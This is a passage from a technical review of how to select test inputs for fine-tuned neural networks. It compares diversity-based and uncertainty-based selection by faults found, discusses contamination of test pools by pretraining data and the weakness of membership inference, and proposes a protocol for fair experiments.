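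Diverse selections looked more useful when they were judged by the number of faults they revealed instead of the number of failures. Aghababaeyan measured variety by geometric diversity, the determinant of *VV*ᵀ, where each row of *V* holds one image's features. For two images with feature vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, this equals sin²θ, so near-copies at 10° score 0.03 and quite different images at 60° score 0.75. In preliminary tests, diversity had no significant relationship with the number of failures in a set. When faults were counted as clusters of failures, the relationship was positive and significant in all 30 combinations of network and set size, but weak, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.39.

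Zhang and colleagues used a similar clustering method, and it changed which selection method looked best on film reviews. The table shows results for one of their networks, again averaged over the four budgets. DAT (distribution-aware test selection) chooses uncertain inputs from those that look familiar and picks at random from the rest.

| Method | Failures found | Clusters found | Error in estimated accuracy, in points |
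|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 123 | 2.0 | 82.6 |
| DeepGini | 69 | 2.0 | 39.9 |
| DAT | 35 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| Geometric diversity | 21 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Random choice | 21 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

DSA found almost six times as many failures as random choice but only half as many clusters. DAT also found the most clusters on the other three film-review networks tested on unshifted data. But across all 22 classification settings, DSA found the most clusters, averaging 10.2, compared with about seven for DeepGini.

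Some of the cluster counts must be wrong. For one malware network, random choice averages 0.25 failures but 4.25 clusters, which is impossible if every cluster contains a failure. Two different film-review pools also have identical cluster counts for all 15 methods.

The estimation errors also need careful interpretation, because Zhang and colleagues calculate accuracy directly from the selected inputs, without the weights that a method such as DeepEST needs. They report an average error of 22.7 points for DeepEST on classification, while Asgari and colleagues found 5.6 to 8.5 points with weighting. The missing weights probably explain much of the difference.

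### Whether a cluster is a cause

Both studies tested their clusters by retraining. If the failures in a cluster share a cause, training on some of them should correct the others. For each of two networks, Aghababaeyan added 85% of one cluster to the original training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15% and on images from other clusters. Before retraining, the networks had been wrong on all of these images. Afterwards, the first network was right on 67% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 28% of the images in other clusters, and the second was right on 69% and 30%. Zhang and colleagues found average gains of 67% to 87% within a cluster and 16% to 32% outside it, depending on the dataset.

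So the clusters group failures that respond to the same remedy. The tests covered only the ten largest clusters per network in Aghababaeyan's study and three per dataset in the other study. Retraining a network on the original data alone would be a useful control, because it would show how many errors extra training corrects by itself.

Failures that respond to the same remedy may still have different causes, and one cause can produce several clusters. Aghababaeyan's features include the true and predicted classes, so if blur from the portable scanner made the hospital's classifier miss both pneumonia and fluid, the two kinds of error would probably form separate clusters. The hospital could test whether blur causes both by blurring clear scans that the model classifies correctly. If both kinds of error appeared, that would be good evidence of a shared cause.

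### Test inputs that the model has already seen

A test pool can also make a model look better than it is if some of the inputs were in the pretraining data. Suppose half of a 10,000-scan pool came from a public collection that the supplier had used for pretraining, including the diagnoses. The fine-tuned model is wrong on 2% of those 5,000 scans and 6% of the others, which makes 400 failures, or 4% of the pool. On new patients, the failure rate would be 6%. A random sample from the pool would not reveal the problem, because 4% is the correct rate for this pool.

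The same risk applies to published comparisons. The code in Asgari and colleagues' test pools comes from public datasets, so models such as ModernBERT and Phi-2 could have been pretrained on some of it.

Membership inference tries to detect this by guessing from a model's behaviour whether it saw an example in training. According to *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), such methods exploit the fact that models tend to be more confident on training examples. But a language model may also give a sentence a high probability because it is a common phrase. The paper adds that the signal is hard to isolate in large language models because their training data is so vast and texts inside and outside it are so alike.

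In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on models with public training data and up to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the methods barely beat guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it, so a method could succeed by recognising a text's date.

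Stronger methods train many comparison models, some with the example and some without it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested this on models with up to a billion parameters. It worked better than guessing, but the AUROC stayed below 70% in practical settings. A deployer would struggle to copy the method because it requires repeated pretraining on data similar to the missing data.

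Researchers are still working out how to measure these methods fairly. The *OLMo-Detect* (2026) benchmark controls for misleading differences between seen and unseen texts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study of OLMo 2, whose training data is public. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that the usual metrics are unsuitable for language models.

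A weak detector is a poor way to clean a test pool. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test questions were in the pretraining data, and a detector flags 20% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 65 questions, only 20 of which were in the data, and miss the other 80 that were.

Dates are more reliable, because a scan taken after the supplier released the pretrained model cannot have been in its pretraining data. Scans of the same patients in the hospital's own fine-tuning data could also make the pool look easier, and the hospital can check for these.

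### A protocol for a fair experiment

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by starting with a model whose pretraining data is public, such as OLMo, and hiding that data during the experiment. The same steps would work for an image model with public data.

1. List what the methods may use before the experiment starts. For a deployer who did the fine-tuning, the list might include both models' weights, the fine-tuning data and 30 checkpoints. For someone who downloaded the finished model, it might include only the weights. Compare methods only under the same list.
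2. Give the pretraining data to someone outside the team. No method may use it, even to choose a layer, a threshold or a weight. The same applies to the source test set unless it is on the list.
3. Build the pool from inputs created after the pretrained model's release. Include at least one natural change, such as a new scanner, and remove inputs that duplicate the fine-tuning data.
4. Charge every new label to one budget, including labels for training, tuning and second opinions. With a budget of 300, a method that needs 80 labels for tuning has 220 left.
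5. Reserve part of the budget, perhaps 100 of the 300 labels, for a random sample of the whole pool. Draw it before any method ranks the inputs. It provides a separate estimate of the failure rate and a chance to catch confident errors.
6. Report the failures found, the distinct faults and the error in the estimated failure rate, with the results for random choice and a simple confidence score alongside. Use the same clustering for every method, and give each method the weights that its estimate requires. Repeat the experiment with several fine-tuning seeds.
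7. Open the pretraining data only after the results are final, and use it to explain the failures that each method missed.

In the last step, the researchers might find that a missed failure resembles many pretraining examples with a misleading feature, such as the letter P on scans of very ill patients. That would suggest the model inherited the error from pretraining. If nothing in the pretraining data is similar, the model may have lacked relevant examples. If the pretraining data contains a near-copy with a different diagnosis, the two datasets may define the disease differently.

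The researchers may well think of improvements to a method while doing this. They would then need a new pool to test the improved version, because the old pool has become part of its tuning data.
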